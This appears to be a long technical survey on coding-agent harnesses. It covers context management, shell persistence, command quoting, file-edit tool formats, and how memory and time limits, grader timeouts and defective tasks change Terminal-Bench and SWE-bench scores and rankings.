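| Method | Solved, 32,000-token window | Cost per task | Solved, 128,000-token window | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | $0.31 | 48.1% | $1.42 |
| Removal | 44.9% | $1.29 | 50.8% | $1.55 |
| Removal with recall | 45.7% | $1.32 | 51.4% | $1.55 |
| Summary | 46.3% | $1.02 | 50.0% | $1.57 |
| Combined | 45.7% | $0.94 | 50.9% | $1.48 |

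All four methods prevented every overflow, which accounts for most of the gain in the small context window. Runs without any of these methods used little compute there because most ended early. In the large window, the average gain was only 2.7 percentage points.

Success was about the same whether the harness removed old results or summarised them. On Terminal-Bench, the two methods' averages were within 0.3 points of each other at both window sizes. The combined method had the lowest average cost of the four at every window size. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a harness that also reduces older results in stages.

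The models rarely used the stored originals. In over half of the settings with recall, no model ever called it, and removal with recall scored 0.36 points lower on average than removal alone. This resembles the unread pages and reports, but here the agent had already seen the result once.

*The Complexity Trap* (2025) also found that removal and summaries led to similar success rates. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of tasks with removal and 53.8% with summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 35.6% with removal and 36.0% with summaries. When Gemini's thinking mode was on, its success rate was five percentage points higher with removal than with summaries.

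The two papers differ on cost. Removal was consistently the cheapest method in *The Complexity Trap*, but in Fan and colleagues' experiment, summaries cost less than removal in the small window. One likely reason is that Fan and colleagues' removal method starts only when the window is 85% full, and runs in the small window still came close to filling it. Removing results earlier, as the combined method does, keeps the conversation shorter and leaves less to summarise.

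## Shell and file tools that behave inconsistently

A command can finish quickly, print little and still go wrong because the harness did something other than what the command was meant to do, or misreported what it did. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, calls this mismatch the intent-execution gap. For example, an edit tool may replace every matching function call when the model is trying to replace only one, or a shortened output may leave out the test failure that the model needs to see.

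Errors in the two directions can combine. If the edit tool changes every match and reports only that the edit succeeded, the file is damaged but the model has good reason to think it is fine.

### What the shell keeps between calls

The same command can affect the next call differently, depending on whether the harness uses fresh shells or a persistent one:

| Command in the first call | Next call, fresh shell | Next call, persistent shell |
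|---|---|---|
| `cd src` | Starts in the original directory, unless the harness restores the new one | Starts in `src` |
| `export PORT=8080` | `PORT` has no value | `PORT` is 8080 |
| `./server &` | The server may still run, but `jobs` and `wait` can't find it | `jobs` and `wait` work |
| `set -e` | No effect | The next failing command can end the session |
| A command with an unclosed quotation mark | Starts normally, after a syntax error in the first call | The shell is still waiting for the closing mark |

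If the harness starts a new shell for each call, a model that treats the shell as persistent might activate a Python environment in one call and install packages in the next, which would put them in the wrong Python. Joining the two commands with `&&` in a single call works whether or not the shell persists.

A persistent shell keeps harmful settings as well as useful ones. For example, `set -e` makes a shell exit as soon as a command fails. Programmers often put it at the top of a script to stop the script after an error. In a persistent session, the setting stays on, and a later failed command can end the session itself.

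Huang and colleagues saw this happen to Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash in a web application task with several parts, all in one terminal session. In the third part, the model had a complete plan but began a batch of commands with `set -e`. When a later command returned a non-zero status, the shell exited, and the model lost the session and all the remaining parts. Even a `grep` that finds no match could have caused this, because it returns 1.

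GLM-5.3-Flash broke its terminal session in 13% of its runs on these tasks. Most broken sessions for GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna came from `set -e` or from `exit`, which closes the shell directly. A model can use `set -e` safely by putting the commands in parentheses, as in `(set -e; make; make test)`. Bash then runs them in a separate copy of the shell, and only the copy exits. The harness could also open a new session and tell the model that the old one has ended.

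### Quoting and multi-line text

A shell gives special meanings to quotation marks, dollar signs, backticks and several other characters, so text that contains them can change when a command writes it to a file. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test how well models handle this with 56 small tasks, which they based on faults from their own agent sessions and from public bug reports. The model gets one attempt at each task and passes if the final state exactly matches the expected one, whatever method it used.

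In one task, the model has to create a file with two lines that contain a backslash, both kinds of quotation mark, the word "date" between backticks, and `$(pwd)`. If the model puts this text in double quotes after `echo`, Bash runs the program `date`, replaces `$(pwd)` with the current directory, and treats the text's own double quote as the end of the string. Single quotes prevent this, but the model then has to handle the text's own single quotes separately. A here-document is often easier for several lines. With a quoted delimiter, as in `<<'EOF'`, the shell copies the text unchanged, but with `<<EOF` it still runs commands and fills in variables.

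The stronger models handle this well when their commands go straight to Bash, and the six best of eight passed 91.1% to 100% of the tasks. Things go wrong when the harness puts the command inside another one. Suppose the model writes `echo "hello world"` and the harness runs

`bash -c "echo "hello world""`

The outer shell takes the second quotation mark as the end of the string, so the inner shell receives `echo hello`, prints "hello" and returns status 0. Commands sent to another machine through `ssh` or into a container through `docker exec` can also pass through an extra shell.

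Li and colleagues ran each model's replies directly and then again through an extra shell. They also added one sentence to the instructions and collected new replies. The sentence described the extra shell but gave no advice on quoting.

| Model | Run directly | Same replies, extra shell | New replies, told of the extra shell | Those new replies, run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% | 55.4% |
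| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | 80.4% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 83.9% |

The extra shell lowered the eight models' scores by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. The replies were identical, so the models' ability to write commands can't explain the drop. Even on the 14 tasks with harmless text, scores fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models use double quotes in ordinary commands too.

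For GPT-5.6 Sol, the total change is the sum of the damage and what the model recovers when it knows about the extra shell:

−64.3 + 60.7 = −3.6 points.

The extra shell mattered more than the difference between 94.6% and 91.1% suggests. Six of the eight models recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points, while Qwen3.5-27B recovered nothing and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did slightly worse.

The last column of the table shows the effect of a wrong description. When the instructions mentioned an extra shell that didn't exist, the six models that had adapted lost 28.6 to 64.3 points compared with their ordinary replies. A harness builder who changes how commands reach the shell therefore has to change the tool description too.

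Repairing the harness is better than relying on the model to adapt. The harness can escape the special characters when it inserts the command, or save the command to a temporary script and run that. In all 448 replays, both methods gave the same result as running the command directly. Structured tool calls still need correct quoting, because the text in the command field goes to a shell. Six models passed 85.7% to 98.0% of attempts when they used such calls and 95.4% to 99.3% when they wrote the command as plain text.

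Many of these failures would be hard for an agent to notice, because between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing commands, depending on the experiment, returned exit status 0. A real agent could still inspect the file and try again, which QuoteBench doesn't allow. The tasks concentrate on difficult characters, so the scores don't measure how often quoting causes failures in ordinary work.

### Four ways to edit a file

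Agents can avoid much of the quoting problem by editing files with a separate tool, whose text doesn't pass through a shell. Harnesses use four main formats for these edits. In exact string replacement, the model gives the old text and the new text. A patch lists the lines to remove and add, usually with unchanged lines around them to show where they belong. A line-based edit identifies the lines to change by number, and a whole-file write replaces the file's contents.

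Each format has its own weak points:

| Format | The old text occurs twice | The file has changed since the model read it | The path is wrong or out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string replacement | The tool changes one match, changes all of them or rejects the edit | Usually fails, because the old text is no longer there | Fails |
| Patch | The surrounding lines may fit both places | Fails, or goes in nearby if the tool allows small differences | Fails, possibly after changing other files in the patch |
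| Line-based edit | The line number selects one | Can overwrite the wrong lines | Fails |
| Whole-file write | Not a problem, since the model rewrites everything | Erases the newer changes | Creates an unwanted new file, or fails |

An agent can easily end up with an outdated copy of a file. It may read a file, run a code formatter, and then try to edit the text as it was before formatting. Exact replacement usually fails in this case, which forces a retry but does no damage. A line-based edit is riskier. If the formatter has added one line near the top, every line number below it is off by one, so the edit may change the wrong line.

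*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) lists the faults that make Copilot's line-numbered edits invalid, including a file name or line number that wasn't in the model's prompt and added lines that repeat the code just above them. Copilot's format also includes the lines to delete, so a tool can compare them with the file before it applies the edit. A tool couldn't make this check if the edit gave only line numbers.

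Whole-file writes are simple but inefficient for long files, since the model has to reproduce every line to change one. It may also accidentally omit something.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found a string-replacement tool in 5 of 13 open-source agents. An agent can also work without a dedicated edit tool. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering* and note that mini-SWE-agent, which offers only Bash, reports results on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as much larger harnesses. Those results come from different models and dates, so they don't rule out a benefit from edit tools.

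### One edit that changes two settings

Suppose a settings file contains the line `timeout = 30` twice, once under `[server]` and once under `[database]`. The user wants to raise the server's timeout to 60, so the model requests an edit that replaces `timeout = 30` with `timeout = 60`.

A tool that replaces every match changes both settings. The shell command `sed -i 's/timeout = 30/timeout = 60/'` does the same, because it applies the replacement to each line. If the result contains only a message that the file was updated, the model will probably test the server, see the test pass and finish, leaving the database timeout twice as long as it should be.

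The old text can also match part of a longer line. If the file also contains `timeout = 300`, the same request changes it to `timeout = 600`.

A stricter tool rejects the request and reports that the text occurs more than once. The model then resends the edit with the `[server]` heading included in the old text, which makes it unique, and the tool changes one line. If the tool also returns a diff (a list of the removed and added lines), the model can confirm this without opening the file. A diff would have shown the unwanted change to the database even with the tool that replaces every match.

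The strict rule leads to more rejected edits. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes three common string-edit errors in runs of the harnesses SWE-agent and OpenHands: the text to be replaced is missing from the file, appears multiple times, or is identical to the new text. Weaker models made more of these errors than stronger ones such as Claude 4.

Failed edits seem to increase an agent's running time and cost more than they reduce the number of tasks it solves. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) tested a tool that edits named parts of a program, such as a function, instead of replacing matched strings. When GPT-5-mini had to use string replacement, its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but its cost rose by 38.7%. The agent usually got the edit right after more attempts and checks.

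### Matching text that is only similar

Many failed matches come from small differences such as a missing space, so some tools accept approximate matches. The edit tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* tries nine methods in order and stops at the first that finds a match. It first looks for the exact text, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines. Later methods ignore indentation or convert escaped characters such as `\n`. Two methods look for the first and last lines of the text to be replaced and score how similar the lines between them are, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical.

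Ignoring trailing spaces is almost always safe. The anchor methods are more likely to find the wrong place, for example when two functions begin and end with the same lines. Ignoring indentation is also somewhat risky in Python, where indentation determines which statements belong together. A tool that accepts approximate matches should therefore return a diff, because the model's context won't otherwise show which text the tool replaced.

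Among other harnesses, Claude Code requires one exact match for an edit, while Gemini CLI can have a model repair an edit that doesn't match, as Barbaste and colleagues describe. The repair saves the agent a turn but may not be what the agent intended.

### Grok 4.2 and a tool that only created files

A tool that works as designed can still fail often because the model expects it to behave differently. Gupta and colleagues gave xAI's Grok 4.2 a tool called `file_write`, which could create new files inside the workspace but could not overwrite existing files or write anywhere else. The tool's error rate on SWE-bench Verified was near 44%.

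In 74% of the errors, the tool rejected Grok 4.2's attempt to save a temporary script in `/tmp`, the usual place for such files on Linux. In the other 26%, Grok 4.2 tried to rewrite an existing file, for which the harness had a separate tool, `file_edit`. The agent's instructions probably contributed to the `/tmp` errors, because they told it to write a script that reproduced the bug.

The agent could easily recover from these errors because it got an error message and could use another path or tool. Grok 4.2 still solved 77.56% of the tasks. A high rate of tool errors therefore isn't strong evidence that a model is bad at the task itself, though each error uses up a turn.

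### Why the familiar format works better

Models learn to use tools partly by practising with particular ones during training. A model that has made thousands of edits in one format is more likely to get that format's markers, field names and spacing right than those of a format it knows only from a description.

Gupta and colleagues found several such preferences:

- GPT models prefer `apply_patch`, OpenAI's own patch format.
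- Grok 4.2 did poorly with one tool for both viewing and editing files, and better when the same functions were in separate tools.
- Line numbers in file listings help most models, but Grok 4.2 had trouble separating them from the text.

The last of these can easily cause a failed edit. If the model copies a line number into the old text, the tool won't find a match.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) chose search-and-replace blocks because it found the standard patch format unnatural for language models, which learn mostly from ordinary code without a plus or minus sign before each line. This seems to conflict with the preference of GPT models for patches. Both findings make sense if familiarity matters more than the format itself, because enough training on patches can make up for their rarity in ordinary code.

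Some harnesses therefore change the edit format to suit the model. Aider has 13 edit formats, and OpenCode chooses between string replacement and patches, according to *Inside the Scaffold*. A harness can also accept several versions of the same request. Grok 4.2 used various names for the range of lines to read, such as `lineStart` and `startLine`, and Gupta and colleagues' reading tool recognises them all. Accepting different names is safer than approximate text matching because the intended meaning is clear.

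### Simple Strands Agent

Gupta and colleagues built their harness, Simple Strands Agent, to narrow the intent-execution gap in both directions. Every shell result has separate fields for the command, its status, exit code, output and error text, so the model doesn't have to infer from the wording whether a command worked. The edit tool works on whole lines and rejects text that matches only part of a line or occurs more than once. It then returns an error describing the problem so that the model can send a more precise edit. The tool allows small differences in spacing and returns a diff after a successful edit.

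They compared the Simple Strands Agent harness's scores with those that model providers had published on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Deep-SWE, which has larger programming tasks. The published scores covered 66 pairs of a model and a benchmark, across seven model families. Simple Strands Agent matched 44 of these scores, exceeded 17 and fell short of 5.

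A score counted as matched if the published figure lay within the 95% confidence interval of the harness's average over five runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, these intervals extend about four points each way, so GPT-5.4's score of 72.58% counted as matching a published 75.1%.

The result is good evidence that one fairly simple harness can get close to providers' own scores with many models. It doesn't show how much any one remedy contributed, because every run used the structured results, the strict edits and the diffs. The tools and instructions also varied by model family. For example, some Claude prompts included an instruction to make a large number of tool calls, but under the same prompt Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number.

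The published scores came from other harnesses, with their own prompts and computing resources, so a difference between two scores could have many causes. A leak also raised some SWE-bench Pro scores, because the public containers include later versions of the code that can reveal the answer. When Gupta and colleagues removed those versions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, below the published 53.4% that it had exceeded. Measuring how much returned diffs help, for example, would require running the same models on the same tasks with only the diffs switched off.

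Gupta and colleagues measured one repair separately and found a large effect. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at first solved only 42% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with a published 62%. The model sometimes misplaced the special markers that separate its reasoning from its tool calls. The server then parsed the misplaced marker as part of the tool's name, and the harness rejected the name as invalid.

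The model couldn't see the stray marker, so it concluded that it had used the tool incorrectly. In one run, it stopped trying to read the file it needed and started a search instead. After the repair, the server reported a malformed reply as an error, and the harness asked the model for a new one without adding the bad reply to the conversation. The score rose to 64.64%. The increase shows how much an inaccurate report can hurt an agent's performance, but the fault was in reading the model's replies, so the result is little evidence for or against strict edits or diffs.

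## How limits and tool faults change benchmark scores

A tool fault lowers a benchmark score only if it ruins a run that would otherwise have passed. Let *p* be the pass rate an agent would have without faults, and *f* the share of its otherwise successful runs that faults destroy. The observed score is

p(1 − f).

Suppose agent A would solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks if nothing interrupted it, but hung commands and killed containers turn 6% of those successes into failures. Its score is 0.70 × 0.94 = 65.8%. Agent B would solve 68%, but it loses only 1% of its successes this way, so it scores 67.3% and ranks above A.

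If both agents lost 6%, A would still lead, by 65.8% to 63.9%. Faults that affect every agent equally shrink the gaps between scores but keep the order. Rankings change when some agents lose more than others, as happened in the TRIPWIRE tests when only the input connection changed.

The number of faults in the logs is a poor estimate of *f*, because many faults occur in runs that would have failed anyway. Faults can also raise a score. If a broken check passes a share *g* of the runs that should fail, the score becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a broken build left the grader for the task `overfull-hbox` without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong results. After the repair, the task's average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

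### Anthropic's test of memory and processor limits

Container systems control resources with two numbers, a guaranteed amount and a ceiling at which they kill the container. If the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that was going well.

Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's specified resources, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed them temporarily.

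In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment that tested six settings for resource limits, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resources a container could use | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specified amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
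| Up to 3 times the specified amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

As resources rose to three times the specified amount, errors fell by 3.7 points but the success rate barely changed. Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, so preventing the crashes added few passes. In this range, *f* was much smaller than the error rate. It may not have been zero, since scores varied by just under 2 points, which could hide a small real gain.

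As resources rose beyond three times the baseline, errors fell by another 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, those runs would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. The rest must come from runs that hadn't crashed before, in which the agent could now install large libraries, start expensive subprocesses or run test suites that need a lot of memory. The extra resources therefore raised *p* as well as lowering *f*.

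In the task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on each other. Some LLMs begin by installing the usual Python data-science libraries. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other LLMs write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. Both approaches lead to a correct answer when the limits are generous, but tight limits favour the second.

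The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with 10 attempts at each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points, probably because these tasks need fewer resources. The effect had the same direction for other Claude models on Terminal-Bench, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed resources and the ceiling separately, and setting the ceiling high enough to prevent crashes but not so high that it raises scores by more than the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that ceiling was three times the specified resources. Anthropic also recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators publish and match their settings.

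### What a task time limit measures

A task's time limit usually counts real elapsed time, including queues at the model's server, retries, downloads and the agent's own waiting. As a result, two agents can do the same work, but only one may finish in time.

The speed of the model's servers alone can determine whether a run times out. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work together, reports that server speed ranged from 37 to 74 tokens per second over a week, depending on load and not on the model. Writing 60,000 tokens would take 27 minutes at the lower speed and 13.5 minutes at the higher one, so a 20-minute limit would stop only the slower run. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but hasn't measured this effect. A model's provider can reserve hardware for its evaluations, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

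Agents can also use up their time limit by waiting longer than necessary. Terminus 2 waits as long as the model specifies, so a model that allows 60 seconds for each of 20 commands that finish in 5 seconds wastes over 18 minutes. Codex's newer shell tool returns when a command finishes, so the same choice wastes no time there. Agents can also spend time on unnecessary work. Terminal-Bench (2026), which introduces a set of very long tasks, reports that agents often ran full test suites of well over 20 minutes when a few targeted tests would have been enough.

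*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* identifies two further causes in the logs of Simple Strands Agent. If the model's servers can't keep up with all concurrent runs, retries and delays leave less time for solving the task. Running several tasks on one machine also splits its network bandwidth, which slows the downloads that nearly every task needs.

To see how much the limits mattered, Gupta and colleagues ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the benchmark's memory and time limits, then without them. These are eight of the results, with each model's place among the 13:

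| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 | 1st to 2nd |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 | 2nd to 1st |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 | 3rd, unchanged |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 | 4th, unchanged |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 | 5th to 7th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.4% | 7.0 | 6th to 8th |
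| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 | 9th to 5th |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 | 12th to 13th |

Gupta and colleagues summarise the gain as 5 to 10 points. The average over the 13 models is 5.6 points, but six of them gained less than 5. Each score has a margin of about 4 points either way, so the change at the top could be due to chance, but GPT-5.2's gain is too large to be. Gupta and colleagues don't intend these tables for comparing model families, whose prompts and tools differed. They also removed both kinds of limit together, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the extra time.

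Buchanan and colleagues changed only the time limit, raising it to as much as 32 times the standard limit for each task. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. With the longest limit, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for the mini model. Most of Codex's apparent advantage therefore came from its speed. Its shorter waits could be part of the reason it was faster, but the experiment didn't test this.

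More than half of the failed runs in the study's data ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, but the harnesses ran different models, so these figures don't show which harness is slower. Some of the runs that timed out would still have failed with more time. Small models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved many more tasks as the limit rose, but levelled off well below the strongest models.

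Time limits also matter for high-scoring models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% under standard time limits, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports 92.1% with four-hour limits and repaired tasks, so the longer limits explain only part of the increase.

An evaluator can remove the effect of server speed by replacing the real clock. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) describes a token clock, which advances by

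Δt = n / κ,

where *n* is the number of tokens the model generates and κ is a fixed number of tokens per simulated second. With κ at 50, writing 60,000 tokens always takes 20 simulated minutes, however busy the servers are. For shell work, the evaluator would still have to add the time that commands take. *Avalon-M1* does something similar by calculating the length of the longest chain of dependent work, including tool time.

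*CoworkerBench* (2026) simulates a working day in an organisation, and its clock moves only when the agent makes a call. Agents therefore miss deadlines mostly because they do things in the wrong order or misjudge when to wait. Such clocks make comparisons repeatable but hide differences in speed that a user would notice.

### Terminal-Bench's eight-hour limit

Terminal-Bench 4.0 still limits tasks by wall-clock time, but gives every task eight hours. In version 2.0, task contributors based the limits on their own resource use, and some were too tight. For 4.0, Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with a lot of headroom and choosing a setting that didn't affect the final results.

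The strongest models now rarely or never time out, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 still times out sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A timeout after eight hours is better evidence of inefficient work than one after 20 minutes, because a short server delay is much less likely to have caused it.

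A generous time limit also prevents some tool faults from affecting the score. The 82-minute terminal hang in the neuroscience study would have ended any run with a one-hour limit, but it would take up only 17% of an eight-hour one. The fault still wastes time and money, so evaluators who use long limits should publish run times and token use alongside the pass rate.

Rescoring finished attempts under shorter time limits can show whether a limit affects scores, without any new runs. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning problems, did this with 17 shorter limits, counting a correct attempt as failed if it had finished too late. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, agent system and benchmark, at least one shorter limit kept 99% or more of the accuracy. This method can't show how much accuracy a longer limit would have added, and it assumes that agents would have worked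 the same way under a shorter one. That assumption is doubtful on Terminal-Bench, which has told agents their time limit since version 3.0.

Results from before the new limit can't be compared with those after it, so the release was numbered 4.0 rather than 3.1. A change in the first digit means evaluators have to rerun the agents. A change in the second means they only have to regrade saved work, and a change in the third means they can reuse the old scores.

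### Graders that run out of time

The program that checks an agent's work also has a time limit, so a correct run can end without a score. Liu and colleagues had this problem with their eight-hour research tasks because their final scoring script had a default limit of 300 seconds. One task compiled and tuned code for a graphics processor, and another ran 165 programming problems through a rate-limited model, which took about two hours. The script timed out and wrote no score file.

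They raised the final limit to 1,800 seconds for the graphics task and 10,800 seconds for the programming problems. They also added a separate job that rescored the saved solution, so the agent didn't have to repeat eight hours of work. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of software projects with incomplete requirements, also regrades a submission after a grading error without rerunning the agent.

Benchmarks differ in how they score a run when the grader times out. *WebGrader* (2026), which tests generated websites in a browser, records "inconclusive" if the website didn't cause the timeout. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) treats a timeout as a failure to verify. It gives its checkers, Dafny and Nagini, 30 and 90 seconds respectively to prove that a program meets its specification. Counting a timeout as a failure is reasonable here, because the task is to write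 code that the checker can verify. With an ordinary test suite on an overloaded machine, the same rule would penalise the agent for the evaluator's slow hardware.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score agents that run out of time. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has produced by the time limit, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of runs that hit the limit passed. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, marks such a run as a timeout even if the agent has already written a submission file.

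Evaluators also have to decide whether infrastructure errors count as failures. Gupta and colleagues count them, so that leaving out bad runs can't inflate a score. Buchanan and colleagues excluded runs with such errors, about 27% of the total, from their analysis of failures. If 100 runs include 50 passes, 23 wrong answers and 27 infrastructure errors, the pass rate is 50% when the errors count and 68% when they don't. Neither figure necessarily equals *p*, because the runs with infrastructure errors may have been on harder or easier tasks than the rest.

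### Why rankings stayed mostly stable after repairs

Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve depended on outside software or websites that had changed, and 8 had problems with their environment or resources. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect. In the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks that had resource problems now provide at least 1.5 times the resources the reference solution needs.

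Terminal-Bench (2026) compared 19 agents on the original and repaired versions of the benchmark. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so agents that rarely solve hard tasks had little to gain.

Despite these changes, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979. The formula for rank correlation is

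ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the number of places an agent moved and *n* is the number of agents. A value of 1 means that nobody moved. With 19 agents, 0.958 corresponds to a Σd² of about 48, the same as if 12 agents had each moved two places and 7 had stayed where they were. No agent moved more than three places. The repairs therefore left the broad order intact but could easily change which of two neighbouring agents came first.

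This is good evidence that defective tasks didn't invalidate the leaderboard as a whole, but it doesn't show the effect of the limits, because most of the tasks kept them. A similar calculation from Gupta and colleagues' results gives a rank correlation of about 0.92 between their 13 models' scores with and without memory and time limits. That order was fairly stable too, although GPT-5.2 rose four places when the limits were removed.

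Five tasks accounted for much of the gain when Gupta and colleagues removed the limits. All five are among the 28 that the audit repaired, but only `caffe-cifar-10` became much easier in version 2.1, where its average pass rate rose from 5.0% to 69.2%. The other four stayed below 20%, so fixing their instructions and environment probably mattered less than having enough time and memory.

The audit also describes an earlier repair of the benchmark by the Chinese AI company Z.ai, which installed `procps`, a package of tools for inspecting processes, because Claude Code crashed without it. Z.ai also reduced the number of processor cores visible to one task because its parallel builds had been running out of memory. Z.ai reports that such environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A harness that didn't need `procps` would have gained less from the fixes, so the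 missing package could have affected the rankings.

Faults also waste the evaluator's money. In an earlier version of *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that 28.8% of the tokens agents spent on failed attempts at the changed tasks went on work that the repaired benchmark accepts as solvable.

### Harness choice and repeated runs

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found much smaller differences between harnesses than the 20 to 30 points between Codex and Terminus 2. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Each task was worth 2 points, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

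The two results are compatible. The three harnesses Vats and Golev compared may work at similar speeds, while the gap between Codex and Terminus 2 mostly disappeared when agents had more time. How much a harness matters therefore depends on the time limit as well as the harness's design.

Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, varying far more than success. Each harness also had its own pattern of failures, which was the same for both models: reasoning errors in Goose, idle loops and timeouts in OpenCode, and verification errors and exhausted turn limits in OpenHands. Someone who saw only the OpenCode runs might have blamed the models for the idle loops.

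Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration, producing 60,000 trajectories. The highest and lowest of a configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in how a model picks its next token. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

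If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the data, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points. Two equally good agents could then easily differ by 4 points. Averaging five runs of each agent reduces that difference to about 1.9 points. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks instead of 500, so its scores would vary about 2.4 times as much if its tasks were equally unpredictable.

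Repeated runs reduce random variation but don't correct consistent faults. If a harness always loses 6% of an agent's successes, the average of 100 runs will be precise but too low. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 87.4%, plus or minus 1.8 points. That margin doesn't show how the score would change with a different time limit or harness.

### Are limits noise or part of the test?

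Terminal-Bench's organisers at first treated time limits as a fixed part of each task. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have led the leaderboard, but it had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, when most had a limit of 5 minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) announced the entry's removal, explaining that "timeouts affect task difficulty", and compared the agent to a student with extra time in an exam. OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits and took first place again. The organisers later listed the changed limits as cheating, but noted that the company said it hadn't known the rule.

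This was fair to the other entrants, who had all worked under the shorter limits, but 5 minutes was not necessarily the right limit. Buchanan and colleagues call any fixed budget an arbitrary operating point, and Terminal-Bench has since moved to an eight-hour limit. The organisers put no time or resource limits on their very long tasks, which can take days.

A tight time limit makes sense when a benchmark is meant to measure speed. *TML-Bench* gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds on the same data-science problems, because producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step are different abilities. With three scores per agent, a reader can see which agents benefit from more time. Memory limits can be useful in the same way, since they separate agents that solve `bn-fit-modify` on a small machine from those that don't.

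Tight limits are hardest to justify when they penalise an agent for things outside its control, such as a busy model server or a neighbouring task that uses the same network connection. A company choosing a coding agent may still want to include server speed, because its programmers will have to wait for those servers too. It should then run the test at several times of day. For comparing what models can do, it is better to set a limit that almost no run reaches and report cost and time separately. *SWE-Clar* instead applies an idle limit to the whole run. By default, its harness stops a run only after 900 seconds without progress from the model or its tools. Long silent work could still trigger this limit, as it can with idle limits on single commands.

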